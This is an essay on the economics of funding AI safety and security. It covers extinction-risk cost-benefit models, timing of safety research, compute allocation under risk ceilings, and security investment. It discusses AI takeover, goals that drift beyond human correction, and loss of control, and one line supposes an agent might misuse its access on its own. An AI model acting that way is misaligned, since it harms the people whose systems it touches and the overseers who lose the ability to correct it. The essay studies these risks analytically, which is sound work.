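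When the exact version of the model includes ten years of costs, the best budget in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the extinction risk is above about 2.4%, or if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80% of the avoidable risk. At a risk of 10%, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, the same figure that Jones gets for a risk of 1%. At a risk of 25%, it is about 25% of GDP a year. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10%, but the question was not about extinction alone and did not specify a ten-year period.

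The lower bound needs a similar correction. In Lashkari's dollar version, it comes to 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person for the whole period. For 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year over a decade, about 0.1% of GDP. So Jones may well be right that countries spend too little, but his model doesn't support the very large percentages for a risk of 1%.

### What the money has to achieve

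The corrected lower bound supports spending $34 billion a year, while the corrected baseline supports spending nothing, although both assume a 1% risk and similar values of life. They differ in their assumptions about small budgets. The lower bound assumes a constant effectiveness of 0.01, which means that doubling a tiny budget reduces the risk by the same percentage as doubling a huge one, so the first few billion dollars do a lot of good. In the baseline case, the first trillion dollars reduce the risk hardly more than the second trillion.

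No data show which is closer to the truth. Jones says only that 0.01 seems plausible, and Lashkari's slides have two question marks beside it. It has the least evidence behind it of any number in the calculation, since there are at least surveys about the risk and decades of research on the value of life.

A government can judge its next $1 billion of spending without knowing what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. If it values 340 million lives at $10 million each, a $1 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. If the risk is 1%, the programme has to remove about 0.003% of that risk. Jones's baseline assumption implies a reduction of only about one in 12 million per billion dollars, so the programme fails the test under that assumption.

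A cautious government might assume the worst about the probabilities it can't determine. Lashkari suggests this as an extension of the model, and it is the same idea as the MaxMinEU rule. If the government is unsure only about the size of the risk, following the rule means spending more. But if it is also unsure whether the money will help, the worst case is a large risk that no amount of money can reduce, so following the rule means spending nothing.

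Another worry is that much of the money would be wasted, or would even do harm. Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower the risk by one in a million if it worked. It would still be worth funding if it had a 50% chance of achieving nothing, because the expected reduction would be one in two million. But if it had a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, the expected reduction would be only one in five million, and the programme would not be worth funding.

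Spending that does harm is therefore a bigger concern than spending that is wasted, and harm is a realistic possibility. Some safety research may speed up AI development, and poor tests can give false confidence. Some people who work on AI safety already believe that others in the field have made the danger worse. Suddenly spending a hundred billion dollars would probably make these problems worse, because funders would have little time to tell good projects from bad ones.

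A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. The charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends save a life in poor countries for roughly $5,000, a tiny fraction of $10 million. An American agency that values only American lives would ignore this comparison, but a philanthropist probably shouldn't.

### What governments pay to prevent other extinctions

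Chevalier (2025) accepts in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, that society should invest significantly more. But she doubts that the value usually placed on a life shows what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She looks at asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but provided little money at first. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA succeeded in changing the path of a harmless one. Chevalier's calculation has four steps:

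1. Without any defence, the yearly chance of a collision fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it is about 2.4 in a million.
2. She guesses that NASA's work has halved this, which lowers the risk over ten years by 12 in a million.
3. For 340 million people, that amounts to about 4,000 lives.
4. The work cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year period. European spending per person is about half America's, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

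A low cost per life doesn't prove that Americans value their lives at only $0.75 million, since they might have been willing to pay more. Chevalier's argument assumes that NASA could have bought more safety at the same price and didn't. If each further reduction in risk would have cost much more, the government might have stopped at a sensible point. She acknowledges that these higher costs would raise the implied value of a life, but still thinks spending is probably low.

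Public indifference doesn't seem to be the reason. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because preventing extinction protects everyone, and the United States, for example, has only about 4% of the world's people. By contrast, Americans who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves and those around them.

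These problems could be worse for AI because nobody can calculate the danger as astronomers calculate an orbit, so voters can't easily tell whether their government is doing enough. Chevalier also fears that if rich countries restrained their own AI development, others might take more risks to gain an advantage. Her comparison with asteroid defence is better evidence of what governments are likely to spend than of what they should spend, because a government can underfund both for the same bad reasons.

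### Whether future generations have to count

Philosophers who want more spending on existential risk often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need this premise, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than they do now. Many voters reject the premise, and it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

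Shulman and Thornley consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. If everyone is equally likely to be a victim, this saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

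These choices are cautious, except for the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think this threshold is easily met and that 0.5 points is a better estimate. But Jones's baseline assumption implies that $400 billion would lower extinction risk by only about 0.0035 points, nearly 30 times less. The two papers use the same method and roughly the same value for a life, so they differ mainly on how much the money would reduce the risk.

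The result also depends on which value of life the government uses. Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 per year of life, the benefit Shulman and Thornley estimate falls to $412 billion, and the package barely passes. At $50,000, an older threshold that many American researchers still cite, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the package would fail, though its best parts might still pass.

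Very little of the package, up to $10 billion, is for AI. Most of the money is for pandemic measures, which Shulman and Thornley can defend without estimating extinction risk. Covid-19 cost the United States perhaps $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century. There is no similar record for AI. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

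Leaving future generations out of the analysis, without assuming they have no value, lets people who disagree about that value support the same spending, up to a point. In Jones's results, counting just one future generation of the same size nearly doubles the budget.

### What safety is worth and what research can deliver

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much a government acting for all of humanity would pay to remove the risk entirely. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Catastrophe can follow in two ways. The AI might take over important decisions with goals that conflict with human welfare from the start. Or its goals might be good at first but later become harmful, with nobody able to correct them. The total probability of catastrophe is

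*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

where *p*₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its goals are wrong at the start, and *p*₄ the chance that people can't correct it later. If all four are 50%, the chance of catastrophe is about 19%.

The formula helps compare kinds of protection. If each of its four probabilities starts at 50%, halving the chance of a takeover halves the chance of catastrophe, but halving the chance of bad initial goals reduces it by only a sixth, because an AI with good goals may still go wrong later. Research that succeeds on one part of the problem can therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe much less than that success suggests. This result depends on the four probabilities, and Growiec and Prettner describe their own values for them as rough guesses.

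They conclude that humanity should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid extinction even if the probability is low, and that it might be better not to develop such an AI at all if the risk can't be reduced to zero. The second conclusion can reverse if welfare keeps rising without limit as people get richer, because the gains from success could then outweigh the loss from extinction. Even then, they find that humanity should be willing to pay a lot for safety.

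Growiec and Prettner describe present spending as an "alarming underinvestment". Supporting that claim requires evidence that more spending would produce effective safety research, as well as a high willingness to pay for it. Their results show that effective research would be worth a great deal, but not how much of it the next billion dollars would buy.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme risks

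Every calculation so far multiplies a probability by a finite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that for some dangers the expected loss may be infinite. This can happen when a probability distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

Suppose the chance that a disaster reduces consumption below some fraction of today's level is proportional to that fraction, so that falling below 5% is half as likely as falling below 10%. In Jones's model, when people are already very poor, halving their consumption roughly doubles the loss of welfare. Each further halving is therefore half as likely but about twice as bad, so it adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit.

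Weitzman thought fat tails were likely wherever people have few observations of extreme outcomes. People then have to estimate how widely outcomes vary as well as their average, and uncertainty about the variation makes extremes more probable. With such tails, his "dismal theorem" implies that society should give up any amount of consumption now to secure a little more in the worst futures. He did not want governments to do this literally. An analyst can get a finite answer by capping the loss, but the answer may then depend mostly on the cap.

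William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He found the second condition implausible because it implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a minute chance of ruin, when they routinely accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Government spending on asteroids also suggests that societies don't behave as the theorem requires.

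Nordhaus's reply works well for the kind of analysis Jones uses. If the worst outcome is that everyone alive dies, and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is enormous but finite. Uncertainty about the probability of that loss then affects the result only through the average probability, so it gives a government no reason to spend without limit.

Weitzman's problem returns if the government counts everyone who might ever live. Nobody knows how many people that is, so both the limit on the loss and the budget would depend on a guess about the distant future. This is another practical reason to begin with people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley do. Weitzman's warning still applies to analysts who replace a wide range of possible harms with one moderate estimate, because the average harm can be far above what most people think is the most likely outcome.

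### Present spending and earlier pledges

There is no reliable total for global spending on AI safety. A pseudonymous forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), gives a figure of just over $100 million for 2024 but cites no source. Some known amounts are of a similar size. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and Congress provided up to $10 million for its American counterpart in 2024. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants from the National Science Foundation. Chevalier reports that Congress and the president were reducing spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets while keeping asteroid defence spending unchanged.

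Companies' spending is harder to determine, partly because the same work can count as safety research or product development. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer and easier to sell. A total that included this work could be many times higher than one that counted only research on loss of control.

Even if the forum estimate is ten times too low, the world spends only about $1 billion a year, or 0.003% of American GDP, far below the corrected lower bound of $34 billion a year for the United States alone. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. At $10 million per life, each $100 billion would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 34,000 to break even. If the risk is 1%, that means removing 0.3% of that risk. Many people who take the danger seriously would expect good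 research to do at least that well, but they have no measurement to support this.

In October 2023 a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They repeated the proposal in the journal *Science* in May 2024. There is no public sign that any major company has adopted it. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of American GDP. A third of that would be roughly $100 billion a year, the same as Jones's figure, but much of this investment pays for data centres, so a third of research budgets alone would be less.

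OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be provided over four years. This was a fixed amount, not a share of whatever OpenAI might own later. If the company's computing power had quadrupled every year, the whole amount would have been only about 1% of the total after two years.

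OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, because the company did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used.

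## When to fund safety research if nobody knows how well it works

The simplest reason to fund safety research before anyone knows when dangerous AI will come is that a five-year research programme is no help against a system that arrives in three years. Early results can also protect every system that companies build afterwards. But researchers who start later have better tools, and they can study the systems that pose the danger instead of guessing what they will be like.

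### Work that should start early and work that can wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that *nearsightedness* favours waiting, because people understand a threat better when it is close. Other effects he describes favour an early start. It is easier to set the course of a small new field than to redirect a large one. When researchers spend time improving their skills or recruiting others, the field can do more in every later year. And some work has *serial depth*, meaning that each stage needs the results of the one before, so hiring more people at the last moment can't make up for a late start.

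Ord recommended more work on course setting, skills and growth over the decade that ended in 2024. For anyone who now expects dangerous systems within a few years, the same reasoning favours direct work on the problem, because new recruits may not have time to do enough work to make up for the effort of training them.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should work early and focus on risks that might come early, because it is uncertain when they will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks later.

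Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives in 5 years and an 80% chance that it arrives in 25. Researchers will have done 100 person-years of safety work by the first date and 2,000 by the second, and each doubling of the total reduces the risk by the same amount. One extra person-year now adds 1% to the total if AI comes early and 0.05% if it comes late. Weighted by probability, these gains are 0.2% and 0.04%, so the early case accounts for five-sixths of the value of the extra work even though it is only a quarter as likely as the late one.

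Someone who does that year of work after the first date gets only the 0.04. Waiting is still better if later work is more than six times as useful, which is possible when today's researchers don't know what problems they will face. Cotton-Barratt thought AI was relatively unlikely to come soon, but that people might still be investing too little in that possibility because they would have no time to correct the mistake.

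Funders can also invest their money and spend it later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that they should probably spend more now. The FTX Foundation, which the paper names as an organisation that could fund such work, collapsed with its parent company in November 2022, so money saved for later may not be there when researchers need it.

### How research reduces a hazard

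These arguments favour early work in general, but they don't show how much protection it could provide. The economist Li Gan tries to calculate this in two preprints from November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a government can promise to keep the danger from AI below a limit without delaying development too long, if it doesn't know how productive safety research is.

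The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard comes from two sources. *State hazard* is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month that the model is in use. *Step hazard* is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both:

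hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × capability gained per month) × e^(−*S*)

Each addition of about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. The knowledge also lowers the hazard from later and stronger models, which is why early research can be so valuable. Without any knowledge, slowing down doesn't help, because a slower company takes the same steps and spends more months exposed at each level of capability.

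Gan takes most of the important numbers from the AI Futures Project:

- At full speed, 18 months pass between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task.
- The chance of catastrophe during those 18 months is 75%.
- It would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.
- A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so a government can afford a year's delay.

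These are one forecasting group's judgements, as Gan notes. He then makes his own assumption that the fall from 75% to 40% is the effect of pausing development for 12 months at the start while safety research continues at its usual rate. On that assumption, a month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. In the paper, research that is half as productive as assumed works at half this rate.

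### Could research work fast enough?

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 per month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month for each. The government also promises that no advance in capability will come more than 12 months late. The shortest time in which a company could meet the ceiling follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 per month, high enough to cause a catastrophe within two weeks on average. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
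2. A company that normally gives 5% of its computing power to safety could give it everything. Gan assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. Twenty times the share therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, and each halving takes 2.9 months.
3. The 5.8 halvings take about 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

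If the productivity of research might be below 0.57, no policy can guarantee that both promises are kept. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation puts all the computing power into safety and leaves none for building the final model.

The result depends heavily on the full-speed risk if the ceiling is fixed. Gan finds that the 0.57 doesn't change when the full-speed risk is lower, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. With the ceiling unchanged and a full-speed risk of 10% (the median answer in the AI Impacts survey), the same formula requires the hazard to fall only about fourfold, and research needs to be only about 0.21 times as productive as assumed.

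Research before the critical period would help too. If it achieved one halving in advance, the remaining work would take about 14 months, and the required productivity would fall from 0.57 to 0.47. This is perhaps the clearest case in the model for funding research today, as long as the results still apply to later systems.

A more serious problem is that, in the model, research can eventually remove almost any amount of danger. Jones, by contrast, assumed in his main case that half the risk was unavoidable. A 57-fold reduction leaves less than 2% of the original hazard, so if research can't remove the last 2% of the final model's state hazard, it can't reach this ceiling, however productive it is.

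### Learning first and developing later

Gan next looks for a policy that would keep both promises. In his main proposal, a company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and give the other seven-eighths to safety research.

This policy works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's method can't determine whether any policy would work. At exactly 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed even if research is as productive as assumed. The chance under the policy is so low because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%.

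Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and they get nothing for the first 30 months. The percentage is small because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which makes the later years far more valuable. The loss is about 1.8 times the value of what customers would have received in the first two years at full speed. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18, the loss rises to 43% of the value of five years of services.

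Better evidence about research would greatly reduce what customers lose under the promises. If the government could rule out productivity below the assumed level, rather than only below 0.69 times that level, 7.5 months of learning would be enough and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services. Gan therefore considers it important to measure how much safety research reduces hazard. This gives funders a reason to pay for measurement early, even though measurement doesn't itself reduce the danger.

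A government could instead fix the share of computing power that goes to safety. The development dates would then be predictable, but the danger would depend on how well the research works. Under the ceiling, the dates would be uncertain, because it would delay development by 25 months if research were half as productive as assumed and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

### When waiting is better

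A month spent on safety research instead of development yields knowledge but adds a month of exposure to the current model. The benefit of that knowledge is proportional to the hazard still to come. At the start of Gan's scenario, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so the benefit is much larger than the added risk. By month 16, the current model is dangerous and little time remains to use new knowledge. With safety research at its usual share, a pause that late raises the total risk.

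A later pause could be better because stronger models may make researchers more productive, and because what people learn about weak models may not apply to strong ones. Gan tests both effects with a 12-month pause that moves the computing power used for capability research to safety research. Without the pause, the risk is 75% in every case.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
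|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Better tools alone don't justify waiting in this scenario, even if they triple research productivity. Waiting helps noticeably only if early knowledge also becomes outdated, and then it lowers the risk by just 3 points. Starting too early therefore does fairly little harm here, though a larger rise in productivity or a faster loss of knowledge could change that.

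Ord's distinction between kinds of work can help funders decide what to support first. Research on the quirks of one model may be useless two models later, while research on how to test models, or on why training produces particular behaviours, is more likely to stay useful. A funder who cannot predict when dangerous systems will arrive should fund more of the lasting kind now and keep some money for studying new systems as they appear.

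Delay can also do harm if the research fails. In one of Gan's examples, the government limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and requires 25% for safety, which stretches development from 18 months to 30. If the safety research produces no knowledge, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models. An early pause can still reduce the risk in that case, but only because the company gains computing power during the pause and then passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous, and that assumption may well be wrong.

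### A smaller budget, spent early

Few governments would make customers wait 30 months. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same model and judgements to ask what a government could achieve if customers gave up much less and faced no delay. In this case, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about 0.4% of the five-year value.

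If the company spreads the extra safety research evenly, safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead uses the same budget earlier, giving safety about 26% for roughly the first 12 months and 5% for the last 6, the risk falls to 52%. Adjusting the share more often, starting at more than a third, lowers the risk to 51%. Better timing alone thus lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points at no extra cost to customers.

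Safety research is more worthwhile early for two reasons. More of the danger is still ahead, so the research can protect against more of it. Customers also lose less, because there is less computing power to divert from them and the models are less useful. In Gan's model, spending should move later only if the productivity of safety research grows by more than 5.5% a month, and even growth that fast may not justify the delay.

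The second reason depends partly on a debatable assumption. Gan assumes that a 5% share of a company's computing power produces as much safety knowledge at the start as in month 18, when the company has eight times as much computing power. If safety research benefits from the extra computing power, as capability research does in the model, early spending loses some of its advantage. The first reason still holds, because research can't reduce danger that has already passed.

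The company could also take the computing power from capability research, which gives researchers more time before each new level of capability but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the main case, customers lose less from cuts to their services if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power once development is complete. The choice makes little difference at this budget, because allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by less than 1 more point. It matters more for larger budgets, since each further cut in services hurts customers more than the last.

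The cheaper way to pay for safety research also depends on how the company divides its computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. With so much going to research, slowing capability research is the cheaper option. However, the 73% includes free users and some safety work, so the share spent on capability research may be low enough to reverse that conclusion.

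If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the early-spending plan lowers it to about 14%. A smaller danger therefore doesn't change the advice to spend early, but the spending achieves less.

### Choosing a share before the productivity is known

Gan also uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division of computing power for a government that doesn't know how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, including that research is much less productive than assumed, that its results become outdated, that danger continues after development ends, and that safety research also advances capability. He then checks 11,804 divisions by computer and finds the one whose risk is never far above the lowest that an informed government could have achieved on the same budget.

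With the 11.5% budget, and if customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees at the end, the best division is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety research and 35.5% for customers. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capability, a government that knew how well safety research works would have chosen the same division. With larger budgets, or different assumptions about what customers receive once development is complete, a government that doesn't know does at most 0.28 points worse in those ten cases than one that does. When Gan varies other parts of the model, the gap is at most 1.13 points, reached when full-speed development takes 9 months instead of 18.

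This seems to make the productivity of research unimportant, but the budget explains most of the result. Once the government has decided how much customers may lose, it can use the sacrifice only for safety, and more safety research reduces the risk whether the effect is large or small. The productivity matters a great deal to a government that is still deciding how large the sacrifice should be:

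| Productivity compared with Gan's assumption | Risk at full speed | Risk with 14.5% for safety | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 97.9% | 96.8% | 1.2 points |
| One half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 5.2 points |
| As assumed | 75.0% | 58.1% | 17.0 points |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% | 20.4 points |

The same sacrifice adds 17 points of safety in one case and about 1 point in another. A government can therefore apply minimax regret to decide how to use a fixed budget without knowing how productive research is, but not to decide how large the budget should be. If research turns out to be weak, even the best use of the budget would leave a catastrophe almost certain in this scenario, and the government would need some other form of protection.

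### What is known about the productivity of research

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. It is hard to measure even how much safety research is being done. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety received about 6% of its research computing power, but that estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. Counting papers or improvements in test scores wouldn't show how much the risk has fallen, because a model can do better on a test without becoming less likely to cause a disaster.

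A single productivity figure also hides large differences between kinds of research. Some researchers assess what models can do and how they might fail. Others try to make models reliably do what their developers intend, or develop ways to monitor models in use and stop them when something goes wrong. Still others study how society can withstand failures and misuse. Each kind addresses different dangers, and a year of work may achieve far more in one than in another.

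Before paying for a new safety method, a funder should ask whether a useful one already exists. If one does, the money may do more good helping companies adopt it. Developers already have fairly mature ways to filter child abuse images out of training data, for instance, and wider use of them would probably help more than another discovery. But protecting models with public weights is a much harder scientific problem, because users can retrain a model and remove its safeguards.

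AI could make safety research much faster. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Developers increasingly use AI systems to test and oversee others. If this continues, a dollar may buy more research next year than it does now.

But faster research doesn't always mean faster progress in safety. An AI system might produce a thousand proposed methods in a week, and people would still have to find out which ones work. That is fairly easy if the goal is a higher score on a test that measures the right thing, but much harder if the goal is for a model to behave well in a situation nobody has tried. If people also rely on AI for the checking, they may struggle to tell whether the checks are sound.

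Because AI may automate research, funders have reason to save some money for later, but also to pay now for better ways of judging the results. They can support tests with known answers, attempts by independent teams to repeat important findings, and training people to spot flawed arguments. These take time to develop, and researchers will need them before they can trust large amounts of AI-generated work.

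### Research that also makes AI more capable

Some safety research also speeds up AI development. For example, a better understanding of how models work may help developers build more capable ones. If those systems arrive before people are ready for them, the research could increase the danger.

In 3 of his 13 cases, Gan assumes that computing power spent on safety also advances capability, a fifth as much as computing power spent on capability research. Raising safety's share from 5% to 14.5% then speeds up development by only about 2%. The chance of catastrophe under the chosen policy is 58.7% with this side effect and 58.1% without it, both far below the 75% at full speed.

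The side effect does make it harder to choose a budget. Because development finishes sooner, customers lose less than the government expected, so the government could have funded more safety research. An informed government would have done so and lowered the risk by another 5.4 points. In this case, the government mistakenly spends too little on safety, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

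This answer depends on the one-fifth figure, which Gan assumes rather than measures. It also applies to the average project, while funders choose particular ones. The first paper's figures give a rough test for a single project. A month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of later hazard. If a project would bring dangerous systems forward by a month, researchers lose that month, so the project itself has to remove more than about 8% of the hazard to leave people safer. Few projects could plausibly do that, but few would speed up the whole field by a month. A project that brought dangerous systems forward by a day would have to remove only about 0.3%.

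Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for safety research that makes their products more useful. Public money is likely to add more where companies have little to gain, such as independent testing for dangerous capabilities. That work also tends to be less useful for building stronger models, so a government that worries about speeding up AI can still fund plenty of safety research.

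## Spending on data security before the size of the threat is known

If AI turns out to be fairly harmless, much of the research on controlling it will have been unnecessary, but most security spending will still have been useful. Many measures that make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to copy a dangerous model also make it harder for criminals to steal customer records, which happens often. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, cites an industry estimate that the average data breach in 2025 cost $4.44 million. A company can therefore justify much of its security budget without judging how likely a catastrophe is.

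### What needs protecting

Model weights are the most valuable target because training a leading model is very expensive, and a thief who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's monitoring.

Training data can be stolen or altered. Theft exposes personal information and trade secrets. Tampering is harder to notice, because altered data can give a model a weakness that shows up only after release. The developer may then have to retrain the model to remove the weakness.

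AI agents also work with records and systems that belong to other people, such as patient files, company email and payment systems. An outsider might trick an agent into misusing its access, or the agent might misuse it on its own. The simplest protection is to give each agent only the access its task requires.

Security matters more when a loss is permanent. Stolen data is harder to recover than a stolen car, because the owner can't be sure that every copy has been destroyed. The owner may never even notice the theft, since the original file is still there. Sometimes the owner can make the copy useless, as a bank does when it cancels a card number, but a patient's medical history can't be replaced.

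A developer can't disable stolen weights, though their value to a thief may fade. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts models with public weights 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap lasts, stealing one of the best closed models gives a thief at most about a year's lead over someone who waits for a comparable public model. That year could still be very important if defenders need it to fix weaknesses the model can find. The thief may also be able to improve the stolen model with further training.

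A developer that tightens security after a theft protects only its next model. Early protection also has option value, since the developer can still publish the weights later.

### How much a company should spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced the standard economic model of security spending. If a company buys no extra security for its data, its expected loss *E* is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the loss from a breach. Each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability that an attack succeeds, but by less than the dollar before.

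In the simplest version, spending *z* lowers the probability of success from *v* to *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how well the spending works. The company wants to minimise the sum of its security bill and the loss that it still expects:

*z* + *E*/(*az* + 1)

One more dollar of security lowers the expected loss by *aE*/(*az* + 1)². The company should keep spending until that saving falls to exactly one dollar, which happens when *az* + 1 = √(*aE*). The best spend is therefore

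*z* = (√(*aE*) − 1)/*a*

Suppose the expected loss is $100 million and *a* is 0.1 per million dollars, so the first $10 million of spending halves the chance of a breach. Then √(*aE*) is √10, or about 3.16, and the best amount to spend is about $21.6 million. The company still expects to lose $31.6 million, because preventing more of that loss would cost more than it saved. If the expected loss were $10 million or less, the company would do best to spend nothing extra.

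With this formula, the best amount to spend is never more than 25% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also found that, across a wider family of formulas, the best amount was always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This limit became known as the 37% rule.

A manager can follow the same logic without the formula. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an invented manufacturer that estimates how much the next $1 million would save for each of its databases. For a database worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach, the expected loss is $20 million. The first million halves that loss, saving $10 million. The second saves $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million, so the company stops there.

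Estimates of *E* are very uncertain for AI, but the best security budget rises much more slowly than the loss. Suppose the company in the first example doesn't know whether its expected loss is $50 million or $400 million. The best budget is $12 million for the smaller loss and $53 million for the larger, so an eightfold difference in the threat changes the budget about fourfold. Planning for the smaller loss when the larger one is correct costs the company about $75 million, while the opposite mistake costs about $26 million. If it gives the two cases equal odds and spends $37 million, it is at most about $13 million worse off than if it had known the truth. A company can therefore choose a reasonable security budget with only a rough idea of the threat, provided it has some idea of how well security works.

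Spending the most on the weakest point can be a mistake. Gordon and Loeb also tried a formula in which very exposed information is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, extra spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. Research ideas that hundreds of employees know may be too exposed to keep secret at any sensible cost. Weights are easier to protect because few employees need to copy them.

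### Why companies spend too little

So far the company has counted only its own losses. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm, not the company.

Suppose society's expected loss is $1 billion, ten times the company's. Then √(*aE*) is 10 and the best spend for society is $90 million, but the company will choose $21.6 million. If it spent another $68 million, society's expected loss would fall from $316 million to $100 million. The company would receive only about $22 million of that benefit, so it has no commercial reason to spend more. At $90 million, its security bill and remaining expected loss would total $100 million, the same as its expected loss with no extra security.

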